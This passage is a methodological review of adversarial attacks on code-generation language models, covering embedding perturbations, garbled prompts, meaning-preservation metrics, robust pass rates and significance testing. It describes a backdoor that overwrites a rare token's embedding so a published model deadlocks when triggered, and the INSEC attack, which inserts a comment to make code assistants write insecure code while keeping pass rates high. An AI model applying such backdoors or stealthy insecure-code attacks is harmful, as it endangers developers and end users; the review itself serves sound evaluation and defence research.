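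Some models take in a picture as a series of vectors in the same space as the text embeddings. *LatentLens* (2026) found these vectors to be longer than those of text tokens in every model it examined, often by a factor of 10 to 100, with the extra length spread over all coordinates. Setting ε = 0.5 allows vectors of comparable length, yet these models can describe what is in a picture. Their developers trained a connecting network to produce vectors that the language model can use, whereas an untargeted attack searches for vectors that damage the output. The extra length may still cause problems, since *The Unseen Bias* attributes a loss of visual information to the mismatch with text.

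### Is there a "token manifold"?

According to Tai, the collapse occurs because the perturbation often pushes the prompt "to the edge of the token manifold". A manifold is a smooth shape that has the same dimension everywhere and looks flat when magnified enough, such as the two-dimensional surface of a globe. A vocabulary is a finite set of points, so Tai is assuming that these points lie on or near such a shape.

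Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They draw a ball around a token and count the tokens inside as the ball grows. On a smooth shape with k dimensions, the count grows roughly as the radius to the power k, so doubling the radius on a flat sheet roughly quadruples the count. Plotting the count against the radius on logarithmic axes then gives a straight line with slope k. A significant change of slope suggests that the area around the token is not a smooth shape with a fixed number of dimensions.

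All four models examined had tokens that failed the test. Llemma7B, a mathematics model with the same vocabulary size as CodeLlama, had 33 among its 32,016 tokens, and GPT2 had 68 among its 50,257. Even a few failures matter because a manifold has to be smooth everywhere. The estimated dimension was also unstable. For Llemma7B, the median estimate was 4,096 (the number of coordinates) close to a token and 11 further out.

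The researchers acknowledge that a smooth shape with very sharp bends could also fail the test, because the test is only valid up to a certain radius, which they had to estimate by inspecting plots. They also stress that rejecting one structure does not show which one is correct. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) made a stronger claim in an earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models*. They concluded that the tokens of GPT2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B form a *stratified manifold*, made of smooth pieces with different dimensions.

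Either way, there is no well-defined edge for PGD to push a prompt towards, and Tai does not report how far the perturbed vectors were from any token. The phrase could describe a vector that is far from every token before rounding, or a strangely worded prompt after rounding. In the second case, every position holds a valid token, so the prompt can't be outside the vocabulary. "Valid token set" is a plainer term, and anyone with the embedding table can check whether a vector belongs to the set.

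### Nonsense made of valid tokens

A rounded prompt can be gibberish because it strings together ordinary words in an order that makes no sense. It can also contain *under-trained tokens*, which appear rarely or never in the model's training text and can lead to invented answers or garbled output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces these tokens to the tokenizer, which developers usually build separately from the model and on a smaller dataset.

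The paper finds under-trained tokens from the embedding weights and the tokenizer's settings. Its title alludes to SolidGoldMagikarp, the subject of a February 2023 post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. *AnomaLLMy* (2024), which cites the post, finds anomalous tokens from a model's outputs, by checking where the model has low confidence in predicting a single token.

If an attack happened to select such tokens, the collapse would reveal a gap in the model's training but provide little evidence of how well the model handles programming requests. None of this work shows that PGD selects them, and Tai's account of the collapse does not list the tokens in the perturbed prompts.

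Rare tokens are not always near the centre of the embedding space, so we can't assume that a stray vector would easily round to one. Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021), in *STRATA*, found that rare tokens have short embeddings in code2seq, an older model that predicts a method's name from its code. Embeddings grew longer as tokens became more frequent, except that the most frequent ones were short again. Springer and colleagues expected language models to show the same pattern, but according to *The Unseen Bias*, the longest embeddings in text-only models typically belong to rare word fragments and particular bits of syntax.

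The rounding formula is another reason to expect tokens far from the centre, at least for large perturbations. A very short embedding t gives a value of 2x·t − |t|² close to zero, which another token will probably exceed when x is long and the vocabulary has thousands of tokens. At ε = 0.5, rounding should therefore favour long embeddings. These might belong to common words in one model and obscure fragments in another, so the only way to find out is to read the list of tokens.

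Tokens don't have to be rare to hurt a model's performance. Springer and colleagues replaced a variable's name with one token repeated five times and left the rest of the method alone. On the largest Java model, the F1 score (which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model finds) fell from 0.608 to 0.488 when they drew the token from the whole vocabulary, and to 0.360 when they drew it from the tokens with the longest embeddings. Renaming a local variable normally doesn't change what a method does, so the model made more mistakes on the same task.

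### Who can deliver each kind of input

Only someone who controls the model's input layer, normally the person or company running the model, can insert a vector from outside the vocabulary.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* describes how someone who supplies the model can get around this. After rounding failed, the researchers overwrote the embedding of a rarely used token, a run of five exclamation marks, with their optimised vector. An attacker could publish the altered model, and once a company deployed it, anyone who typed the exclamation marks would feed the vector to the model. In the main tests, all four altered models generated text until they reached the 4,000-token limit on every problem, while their accuracy on prompts without the trigger mostly changed by a few points.

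The vector in that attack does belong to a token, but only in the altered model. An evaluator who checks whether an input is valid should therefore use the embedding table of the model under test and, if possible, compare that table with the one in the original developer's release.

Nonsense made of valid tokens needs no such control, since it can go into an ordinary prompt. Control tokens are an exception, because many services remove them from users' text. An evaluation of what users can send should exclude them when it rounds perturbed prompts to valid tokens.

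A developer is unlikely to paste gibberish into their own docstring, and would probably notice if someone else had. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who alters prompts on their way to the model. That attacker could insert gibberish without the developer seeing it, but could just as easily insert a clear request for insecure code, which would probably do more harm than a program that fails to parse.

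## Testing whether the altered prompt still asks for the same program

Deciding whether an altered prompt still asks for the original program requires a standard. Michel and colleagues proposed one in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which concerns models that turn one sequence of text into another, such as translation systems. Under this standard, as stated in a chapter with the same title in a later thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), an attack should keep the meaning of the model's input and destroy the meaning of its output. For a code-generation model, the altered prompt must still ask for the same program, and the generated program must do something else.

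One way to put this into numbers is to require the output to lose more of its meaning than the input does. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered prompts, from 0 to 1. Let q be the score of the clean output and q′ the score of the attacked output. The relative loss in the output is

d = (q − q′) / q

or 0 if the score did not fall. The attack succeeds if

s + d > 1

Suppose the clean version of `count_in_range` passes all ten of its tests. An attack rewords the docstring slightly, so that s = 0.9, and the attacked program passes six tests. Then d = 0.4 and s + d = 1.3, so the attack succeeds. Another attack garbles the docstring, so that s = 0.3, and the program passes five tests. This attack fails because s + d = 0.8: the prompt lost 70% of its meaning, but the program lost only 50% of its passing tests.

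This rule works badly when the model's output collapses. If the garbled docstring leads to a program that doesn't parse, then d = 1 and the sum is 1.3, the same as for the careful rewording. With pass@1, a task is either solved or failed, so d = 1 whenever an attack breaks a task the model used to solve, and the attack counts as a success unless s is exactly 0. The problem is probably milder in translation, where a bad output usually keeps some overlap with the reference. For code, the evaluator has to set a separate minimum for s, so the verdict depends heavily on how they measure s.

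### Small edits can change the request

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that evaluators can use human judgement or automatic approximations to check whether a perturbation preserves meaning. It found that chrF, a score based on the short character sequences that two texts share, helps identify the perturbations that preserve more of the meaning. This held across several languages and models. But the meaning of a programming task can depend on one short word, so a high chrF score may not mean that the altered prompt still asks for the same program.

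Normalised edit distance has the same weakness. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. The description in `count_in_range` has 92 characters. Changing "how many" to "which" takes seven edits, a distance of 0.08, and turns the request for a count into a request for a list. "Count the entries of values from low to high inclusive" describes the original program in almost entirely different words, so a limit on edit distance would reject it while accepting the "which" version.

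Embedding similarity is meant to be less sensitive to wording. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the texts are. But texts on the same subject tend to score high, so a request for a count of certain numbers may score high against a request for a list of them, even though the two ask for different programs.

Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*, measured both distances for five kinds of edit. They made about 1,000 altered descriptions from AlgoLisp, a synthetic dataset that pairs short English descriptions with programs in a small Lisp-like language. The table gives average distances between the original and altered descriptions. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine. The last two columns show how often two models failed on the altered descriptions. SketchAdapt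 combines a neural network with a symbolic search, and the other model is a standard Transformer that Anand and colleagues trained. Both failed less than 5% of the time on unaltered descriptions.

| Edit | Same correct program? | Edit distance | Embedding distance | SketchAdapt errors | Transformer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | No | 0.05 | 0.005 | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Interchange variables | No | 0.08 | 0.043 | 70.0% | 67.7% |
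| Remove redundant words | Yes | 0.13 | 0.044 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | Yes | 0.03 | 0.013 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Change active voice to passive | Yes | 0.54 | 0.015 | 70.2% | 24.9% |

(A single synonym counts as one edit, so the edit distances here seem to count words rather than characters.)

Neither embedding distance nor edit distance separates the edits that change which program is correct from those that don't. Renaming variables moves the embedding less than any other edit, so a similarity threshold loose enough to accept a typical synonym would also accept a typical renaming. A limit on edit distance that excluded both kinds of variable change would leave only the synonyms.

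The same limit would exclude the most informative failures. In the published example of a voice change, the only edit to a request to compute a factorial is moving "given a number a" from the start of a sentence to the end. The model responded with a program that filters an array. A reader would still understand that the program should compute a factorial, so this is a clear adversarial variant.

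A model can also fail when renaming a variable changes the request. One altered description asks for the length of string b instead of string a, but the model still returns the length of a. Because the output hasn't changed, comparing it with the original program would show no effect. Anand and colleagues count this as an error because they score the output against the new correct program. An attack that changes the request can therefore reveal a real weakness if the evaluator updates the reference answer to match.

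*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023), which alters code that a model has to translate, repair or summarise, limits both distances. It may change at most 40% of the code tokens, and the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered code must be at least 0.5. That threshold looks very permissive, because all five of Anand and colleagues' edits had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, including the two that change the correct program. The encoders differ, though, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

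In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Jha and Reddy tabulate, CodeAttack changed between one and three tokens on average. Even these small changes were not always harmless. In one example, the type `byte` becomes `bytes`, which is not a built-in type in C#. CodeAttack's rules also let a replacement token have one operator more or fewer than the original. Jha and Reddy compare this to a typo, but a missing operator can change what a program computes. They score a translation against the correct translation of the original code, so a model loses points even if it faithfully translates the altered code.

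A similarity measure designed for English prose can accept changes that break code. TextFooler, an older attack on ordinary prose, replaces words with synonyms, and it turned the C# keywords `public override void` into "audiences revoked canceling". Each replacement is related to the original word in English, but the result is no longer C#.

### What human raters judge

Human raters can avoid these errors if they are asked whether both descriptions specify the same program. Anand and colleagues instead had two undergraduates rate 100 original and altered descriptions from 1 to 5 for grammar and naturalness. After alteration, the average grammar rating fell from 4.10 to 3.73 and the average naturalness rating from 3.94 to 3.71. Neither rating measures whether the required program changed. Descriptions with interchanged variables even scored slightly higher for naturalness than their originals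 (3.60 against 3.45), although their correct programs differ from the originals'.

Anand and colleagues also convert these ratings into a "confusion" score, meant to show how hard it is to tell altered descriptions from originals. They divide the difference between the average ratings by 5 and subtract the result from 1, which gives averages of 92% for grammar and 94% for naturalness. Ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so the score can't fall below 20%. Two sets of descriptions could also have the same average rating yet be easy to tell apart.

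An altered prompt can closely resemble the original but no longer ask for the same program. To make extra training data, the same researchers masked random words in task descriptions and had the language model BERT fill them in. One task was to check whether an array "reads the same from both ends", meaning that it is a palindrome. BERT changed the phrase to "reads the integers from both ends", which leaves the program no condition to check.

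Jha and Reddy showed three annotators a mix of original and altered code and asked them to label each piece. The annotators labelled 72.1% of the mix as original, but there are no separate figures for the altered pieces, so it is unclear how many of those went unnoticed. The altered code scored 4.14 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 0.71 out of 1 for consistency with the original. The annotators also checked a sample of altered programs and found the syntax correct in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76% of the Python programs. So about 24% to 40% of the altered inputs, depending on the language, were probably broken code, and the attack's success rate includes them.

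A more direct method would be to show a rater only the altered prompt and ask what the function should return for a given input. For `count_in_range([2, 5, 7], 2, 7)`, an answer of 3 would suggest that the prompt still describes the same task, at least for that input. An answer of `[2, 5, 7]` would suggest that the task had changed. A rater who could not answer would have good reason to call the prompt garbled.

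### Running the altered code

When an attack edits code rather than a description, evaluators can run both versions and compare what they do. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for part of their evaluation in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Their attack, Strike, uses a language model to insert code that does nothing, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. It then renames variables and functions. Strike targets models that detect duplicate code, detect vulnerabilities or summarise code, so it does not test program generation.

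Duan and colleagues first audited every altered program without running it. For inserted code, they checked that the original statements were intact and that the new ones assigned to no existing variable, called no function and did not change the program's control flow. For reordered code, they checked that statements which depend on each other kept their order. For three of the four kinds of edit, between 97.9% and 99.6% of the altered programs passed. For the fourth, rewritten loops and conditions, 92.6% passed, 1.8% failed and 5.5% were inconclusive.

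Twelve people who were not authors then rated 330 pairs of original and altered programs for naturalness and similarity. Their ratings agreed moderately well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement). They rated similarity by overall structure and plausibility, and did not have to judge whether the two programs behave the same way.

For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues could run the code, because the functions come from Juliet, a suite of complete C test programs. They put each altered function back into its source file, compiled it and compared its behaviour with the original's. About 88% of the eligible functions gave a usable result, and 98.4–98.8% of those behaved as before. When they counted only attacks that preserved behaviour, the success rate fell from 97.8–98.8% to 96.4–97.6%, depending on the model. Edits that broke the code therefore explain very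 little of Strike's success on this task.

The comparison of behaviour was fairly loose. A vulnerable function only had to trigger the same category of runtime failure as before, and the researchers do not claim formal equivalence. The detectors were also weak, classifying only about 64% of unaltered functions correctly. The other two tasks had no such test because their code consists mostly of isolated snippets.

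The same method would work for a HumanEval prompt only if the attack had changed the code in it, because English text cannot be run.

### False examples in the docstring

Tai checks prompts using the examples in their docstrings, which are the part of a description closest to code. A parser extracts up to three examples from each prompt and records the type and sign of each expected output. The parser got this record wrong for 3.0% of the original HumanEval prompts and for at most 3.7% after mild edits such as synonyms and added comments, so those edits left the examples almost unchanged.

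The parser ignores the rest of the prompt, so an attack could change "how many" to "which" in `count_in_range` without changing the record. Changing an expected output from 2 to 3 would also leave the record the same, because both are positive whole numbers.

Tai also deliberately made the examples false, as described earlier for CodeLlama. One version of the test replaced each expected output with a wrong value of the same type, and another used placeholder values. Across four models, pass@1 fell by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the largest drop, solving ten fewer of the 164 tasks when the wrong values were of the right type. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved one fewer task under each version. Wrong values of the right type lowered pass@1 at least as much as placeholders in all four models, perhaps because they are more plausible, although the differences amount to a few tasks.

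After this change, the description in each prompt specifies one program, but the examples imply another. The hidden tests are based on the description, so a model that ignores the examples still passes. The pass rate hardly changed even though the request did, so a stable pass rate is poor evidence that an edit preserved the request.

The small drop has at least two possible explanations, which Tai's test can't distinguish. The models may give more weight to the description than to the examples, as a programmer might after noticing that the two disagree. They may also have memorized some of the tasks, because HumanEval has been public since 2021, and so need little of the prompt to solve them.

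Tai also estimates how much information the original and altered prompts share. For the PGD prompts, Tai uses a figure of 12.58 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but that is the value measured for renamed identifiers. If PGD garbled the prompts, the true value could be far lower.

In any case, this estimate is hard to interpret as a measure of meaning. Tai added the same security comment to the end of every prompt, so anyone could recover the original by deleting the comment. In theory, no edit can preserve more information. Yet the estimate was only 5.13 nats, compared with 12.41 for synonyms. It is based on a compressed embedding of the prompt, which the added comment presumably changes a good deal.

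### Asking another model

A language model can also read both prompts and judge whether they ask for the same program. This costs little to run, and a good judge would probably notice that "which" has replaced "how many". But the judge may misread a prompt in the same way as the model under test. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) points to evidence that language models struggle with negated instructions, such as a request for an incorrect example instead of a correct one. A judge with this weakness might approve a docstring after an attack had inserted "not".

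Models do not always preserve the request when they rewrite a prompt either. Tai had small Qwen models rewrite prompts in a standard form. The rewrites were supposed to keep the function signature and the required behaviour, but an automatic check rejected 438 of the 7B model's 586 rewrites because they had changed the signature. A stronger model would probably do much better, but its rewrites would still need checking.

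Another option is to give the altered prompt to a second model that played no part in the attack and test the program it writes. If the program is correct, the prompt presumably still contains the request. Tai's rewriting experiment includes such a comparison. For 46 of the 164 tasks, the automatic check accepted a rewrite by the smallest Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 80.4% of these, about the same share as of the other tasks, so most of the requests must have survived. CodeLlama solved only 15.2% of them, compared with 42.4% of the remaining tasks, where the original prompt had received only minor formatting changes. But CodeLlama's total over all 164 tasks fell only from 59 to 57, which suggests that it could not have solved most of the 46 even with the original prompts.

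A test with a weak solver can miss a real loss of information. When Tai cut each docstring to its first sentence, CodeLlama's pass rate fell only from 36% to 30%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's fell from 84% to 50%. The missing sentences mattered for many tasks, but CodeLlama was already failing most of those. The evaluator should therefore use a strong solver and include only tasks that the solver solves from the original prompt.

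A strong solver may succeed even without a description of the task. Tai also reduced each prompt to the function's signature. CodeLlama still solved 22.6% of the tasks, and StarCoder2-7B, tested on 50 tasks, solved 64%, compared with 82% from the full prompts. A function's name can reveal much of what it should do, and a model may have seen the task in training. The filter may also have left some of the description behind, because Tai's parser still gave the right record for 72% of these prompts, compared with 54% after a filter that removed only the examples. If a solver can pass a task from the signature alone, its success on the altered prompt is not evidence that the docstring still makes sense.

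The solver's failure is harder to interpret than its success. An attack on one model sometimes works on others, so a prompt that is clear to a person might mislead both the solver and the model under test. A person therefore has to read the prompts the solver fails on and judge whether they still ask for the same program.

### Prompts that work but that nobody can read

All of this assumes that a prompt has to make sense to a person, but there is evidence that models do not need it to. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), many studies since 2019 have used gradients to find unintelligible prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Some of these prompts also work on other models, including much larger ones. An *evil twin* is a prompt of this kind that leads to much the same output as a particular natural-language prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* reports that many natural-language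 prompts have one.

A docstring that looks like gibberish could therefore still lead a model to the right program. CodeLlama solved three of the 20 tasks under Tai's PGD attack. Those prompts may have stayed partly readable, the function signature may have been enough, or the model may have extracted a request from text that no person could follow.

But evil twins are rare. A search finds them by selecting prompts that produce the same output as the natural prompt. An untargeted attack selects prompts that make the original output less likely, so it moves away from evil twins. The existence of evil twins is therefore little reason to think that a prompt garbled by such an attack still contains the request.

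A person and a model can disagree about what a prompt asks for. A model may solve a task from text that a programmer can't read, yet fail on the rearranged factorial request, which any programmer would understand. Models also differ from one another. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that shuffling the tokens of an evil twin can do more harm than shuffling those of a natural prompt, less harm, or about the same amount, depending on the model family.

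To check whether an altered prompt still asks for the same program, an evaluator needs to consider whether a competent human programmer, given only that prompt, could write a program that passes the original tests. This standard has to be independent of the model's output, because if the output determined what the prompt meant, no output could be wrong.

The model's standard still helps explain a failure. If several independent models can solve a task from an unreadable prompt, the prompt must contain usable information that the model under test failed to use. An evaluator could report this difference between models separately.

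## What a fall in the pass rate shows

An evaluator who knows what an altered prompt asks for still has to judge the program, usually by running tests. With greedy decoding, pass@1 is the share of tasks solved. When the evaluator samples programs at random, the model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so one program per task gives a noisy estimate of pass@1. For a better estimate, the evaluator samples n programs for each task, counts the c that pass, and averages c/n over the tasks.

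Pass@k extends this to the chance that at least one of k programs passes:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n samples all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5, the fraction is 21/252, which gives a pass@5 of 0.92. The more obvious method treats 3/10 as the true probability of passing and computes 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this method consistently underestimates pass@k, while the formula above is unbiased. *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced a family of code models, uses 200 samples per task.

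Pass@k with a large k can hide the effect of an attack. Suppose an attack lowers the chance that a single sample solves a task from 90% to 40%. Pass@1 falls by more than half, but pass@10 falls only from almost 1 to 0.994. Pass@1 better reflects the experience of a developer who takes the first suggestion.

### Worst-case pass rates

A model that copes with one rewording of a task may fail on the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, therefore made several altered versions of each prompt, s in all, and counted a task as solved only if the model solved it from every version. With greedy decoding, their measures are

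robust pass rate = tasks solved from all s versions / all tasks

robust drop = (pass@1 − robust pass rate) / pass@1

robust relative = (tasks lost + tasks gained) / all tasks

A task is lost if the model solves it from the original prompt but fails on at least one altered version. It is gained if the model fails on the original but succeeds on at least one altered version.

ReCode has more than 30 kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms, renamed functions and code that never runs. The edits are random, with no attacker searching for the most harmful one. Wang and colleagues tested nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families. The best of these solved 30.5% of HumanEval, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows the average robust drop with s = 5.

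| What the edits changed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Function name | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| Code syntax | 72.6% | 93.4% |
| Code format | 43.3% | 45.7% |

For the last two rows, the prompts also included half of a reference solution so that there was code to edit. Wang and colleagues concluded that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. That may not hold beyond Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that, across several languages, changes to meaning and formatting caused at least as many failures as changes to syntax.

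The drops are large partly because the test is strict. The docstring row combines ten kinds of edit with five versions of each, so a model can face up to 50 altered docstrings per task, and it fails the task if it fails on any one of them. The largest Python-specialised CodeGen model lost 58% of the HumanEval tasks it had solved. If failures were independent, a 1.7% chance of failure per altered docstring would produce that loss. Failures probably cluster on the same tasks, so the average failure rate per docstring is likely to be higher, but the robust drop is still a poor measure of the effect of a typical rewording. The drop also grows with the number of versions, s, so results from *CodeFort* (2024), which uses ten, are not comparable with ReCode's.

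A worst-case measure is also sensitive to bad prompts. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of original and altered prompts, and for 90% of the pairs, a majority judged that the alteration exactly preserved the meaning. At that rate, about five of 50 altered docstrings would not meet that standard, and any one of them could make the model fail the task. One synonym edit turned "words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" into "words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

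Random edits can help as well as hurt. The same CodeGen model solved 50 HumanEval tasks from the original docstrings and 21 from every altered version, while results changed on 58 tasks. It therefore lost about 29 tasks and gained about as many. Wang and colleagues suggest that gains arguably show a lack of robustness too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Papadakis and colleagues, 2026) examines a related effect, where models write better code from less complete prompts.

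### Newer tests of ordinary wording

Liu and colleagues extended ReCode with six more kinds of edit and newer models, including CodeLlama and Llama 3. The models were most robust to changes to whole sentences and markedly less robust to changes to single words, while the results for character changes were mixed. Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than CodeLlama in some tests. Some of the failures on word changes may have occurred because the edits changed the task.

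To find more realistic edits, *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who use language models to write code. Of 25 proposed kinds of variation, a majority of respondents thought that 18 occur in practice. Across six open models, these variations lowered performance by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% at most. In one case, a docstring asked for the number of distinct characters "regardless of case", and repeating the word "it" elsewhere in the sentence led StarCoder to leave out the conversion to lower case. The resulting program is coherent but fails the docstring's first example.

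*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* measures how much a task description can change before the generated program behaves differently. For each of 900 Java tasks, the method replaces words with others that have similar vectors, sorts the altered descriptions by their similarity to the original, and tries the most similar first. It stops when the new program's behavior on automatically generated tests differs from that of the program generated from the original description. In four older models, including Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2, the first change in behavior came after two or three replacements on average. Robustness was lower for more complex tasks.

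The search took about 14 or 15 queries per task, so roughly a dozen altered descriptions passed before one failed. The paper therefore overstates its result when it concludes that replacing two or three words with close neighbours will, on average, make a model write an incorrect program. Close neighbours are words with similar vectors, which are not always synonyms. "Read" is a neighbour of "write", and in one altered description the task is to replace "a specified protagonist while another character", so some failures may be reasonable responses to a different or garbled request.

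### Comparing the same tasks

The clean and attacked runs use the same tasks, so a comparison should take account of what happened to each one. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks from the clean prompts and 40 from the attacked ones:

| | Attacked program passes | Attacked program fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean program passes | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Clean program fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

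The 70 tasks with the same result both times provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the 30 that changed. If the attack made no difference to the model's chance of success, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The exact test asks how often the coin would give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5:

p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 5)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

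The same 20-point fall could come from 40 losses and 20 gains. Then p would be about 0.01, because a net loss of 20 is less surprising when many results change in both directions. Readers cannot run the test if a report gives only the two pass rates.

The pass rates themselves are also uncertain, especially when there are few tasks. The textbook 95% interval for a pass rate p̂ on n tasks is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If a model solves none of 20 tasks, this interval has zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

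[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), a result of 0 out of 20 has an interval from 0% to 16%. Tai's attack lowered CodeLlama's pass rate on 20 tasks from 75% (interval 53% to 89%) to 15% (interval 5% to 36%). The fall was large, but its size is uncertain.

Both methods treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection. But HumanEval is a fixed set of problems written by a few researchers, so an evaluator can't use either method to determine how the attack would perform on a company's own code.

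### One fall, several causes

A small p-value is evidence that the attack had an effect, but the test uses only pass/fail results. The two invented attacks below both cause the 25 losses in the example above, so their pass rates and p-values are the same.

| Failure on the lost tasks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 1 | 19 |
| Function missing or misnamed | 1 | 3 |
| Crash | 3 | 1 |
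| Time-out | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 1 |

An evaluator can sort programs in this way automatically by parsing each program, looking for the function that the tests call, running it with a time limit, and comparing its answers with the expected ones. The first step that fails determines the label. Attack B looks like collapse. Attack A mostly produces programs that run but return wrong answers, which would fit either adversarial variants or changed tasks.

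The labels are only clues, because a syntax error can be trivial. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) sorted the parse errors of a base model and two further-trained versions, none of them under attack. In the further-trained versions, over 98% of the errors involved brackets, and most were unmatched closing brackets. In the paper's examples, the surrounding code is plausible and correctly indented. Bracket errors made up only 12% of the base model's 216 failures, which were spread over 16 parser messages and two empty outputs. Deleting the extra bracket and rerunning the tests would show whether the rest of a program was a serious attempt.

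When a program fails because its function name doesn't match the one in the tests, the evaluator may be at fault. ReCode changes names such as `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, so the tests have to call the new name or correct programs will fail.

"Wrong answer" is the broadest label. For `count_in_range`, it covers both the strict inequalities and the list of matching numbers. It would also cover a function that contains only the word `pass`, which parses and runs but makes no attempt at the task, so it is closer to collapse. In ReCode's best-known example, a rewording led InCoder to write `!=` instead of `==` in a function that checks whether all numbers in a list differ. The function then gave the opposite of the right answer every time, which is a very different error from an empty function.

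Published breakdowns of failures by type seem to come mostly from settings other than adversarial attacks. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), several language models rewrote programming problems to make them harder, and the researchers sorted the failures on about 1.35 million test cases. On the computationally hardest class of problems (NP-complete), 44.1% of failures were crashes, 33.2% were wrong answers and 22.7% were time-outs. On the easier class, wrong answers were the most common failure, at 46.6%.

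Nearly half of the crashes were syntax or indentation errors, caused by truncated code or by prose in the code block. Another 27.1% came from misreading the input format, which the rewriting had obscured. These figures count test cases, so one unparseable program adds a failure for every test of that problem. Counting programs instead would better distinguish collapse from coherent errors.

Removing information from a prompt can produce the same labels. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) took key details out of programming tasks and found crashes, wrong answers and time-outs among the failures. One original task guaranteed that a stack would always hold at least one card. Without that sentence, the model misinterpreted the task and wrote incorrect code, a failure due as much to the altered prompt as to the model.

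Some models also produce unusable output without an attack. *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025) submitted programs to Codeforces, a site for programming contests. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 35.5% of the outputs were explanations or fragments that could not be submitted as code, and another 16.4% failed to compile. For such a model, a high rate of broken programs under attack would be weak evidence of the attack's effect unless the evaluator also classified the model's failures on the clean prompts.

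### Errors in the measurement

Weak tests distort the comparison even before any statistical analysis. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which uses a language model and automatic mutation to generate extra test inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, exposed many wrong programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), it adds about 764 tests per problem, roughly a hundred times as many as HumanEval had. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by up to 15% in an evaluation of 14 models.

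Better tests can make an attack look stronger or weaker. Suppose they reject 4 of the 60 clean programs in the example above and 12 of the 40 attacked ones, so that the fall grows from 20 tasks to 28. This could happen if the attack causes subtle errors that the old tests missed. If they instead reject 15 clean programs and 3 attacked ones, the fall shrinks to 8, because the model had never solved many of the tasks it seemed to lose.

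Random sampling is another source of error. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* that the ordinary pass rate is up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks a model handles without retries. The gap was largest for models of moderate ability.

This variation can look like a successful attack. A model might always solve 40 of 100 tasks, solve another 40 half the time, and never solve the remaining 20. If it is run twice with the same prompts, it will solve about 60 tasks each time, but about ten tasks solved in the first run will fail in the second, and about ten that failed will be solved. An evaluator who counts only the failures among tasks solved in the first run will report an "attack success rate" of about 17%, even though the prompts did not change.

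Also counting the prompts that go from failing to passing under attack removes this bias. Greedy decoding removes nearly all the variation between runs, but the evaluator then judges each prompt by a single program, which may not be typical of the model. An evaluator who samples programs instead can run the clean prompts twice to see how many results change without an attack.

### Attacks that barely lower the pass rate

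An attacker who wants to plant security flaws has good reason to keep the pass rate high, since a developer may stop using an assistant whose code doesn't work. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, designed the INSEC attack with this in mind. In every request, it inserts the same short comment above the line that the model has to complete. The search for this comment requires only the model's outputs. It changes tokens at random and keeps the versions that produce the most insecure code.

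Jenko and colleagues measured security on 16 types of flaw in five programming languages, using the static analyser CodeQL. They measured functional correctness on a separate set of tasks, in which the model had to restore one missing line of a HumanEval solution. They calculated it as pass@1 under attack divided by pass@1 without the attack.

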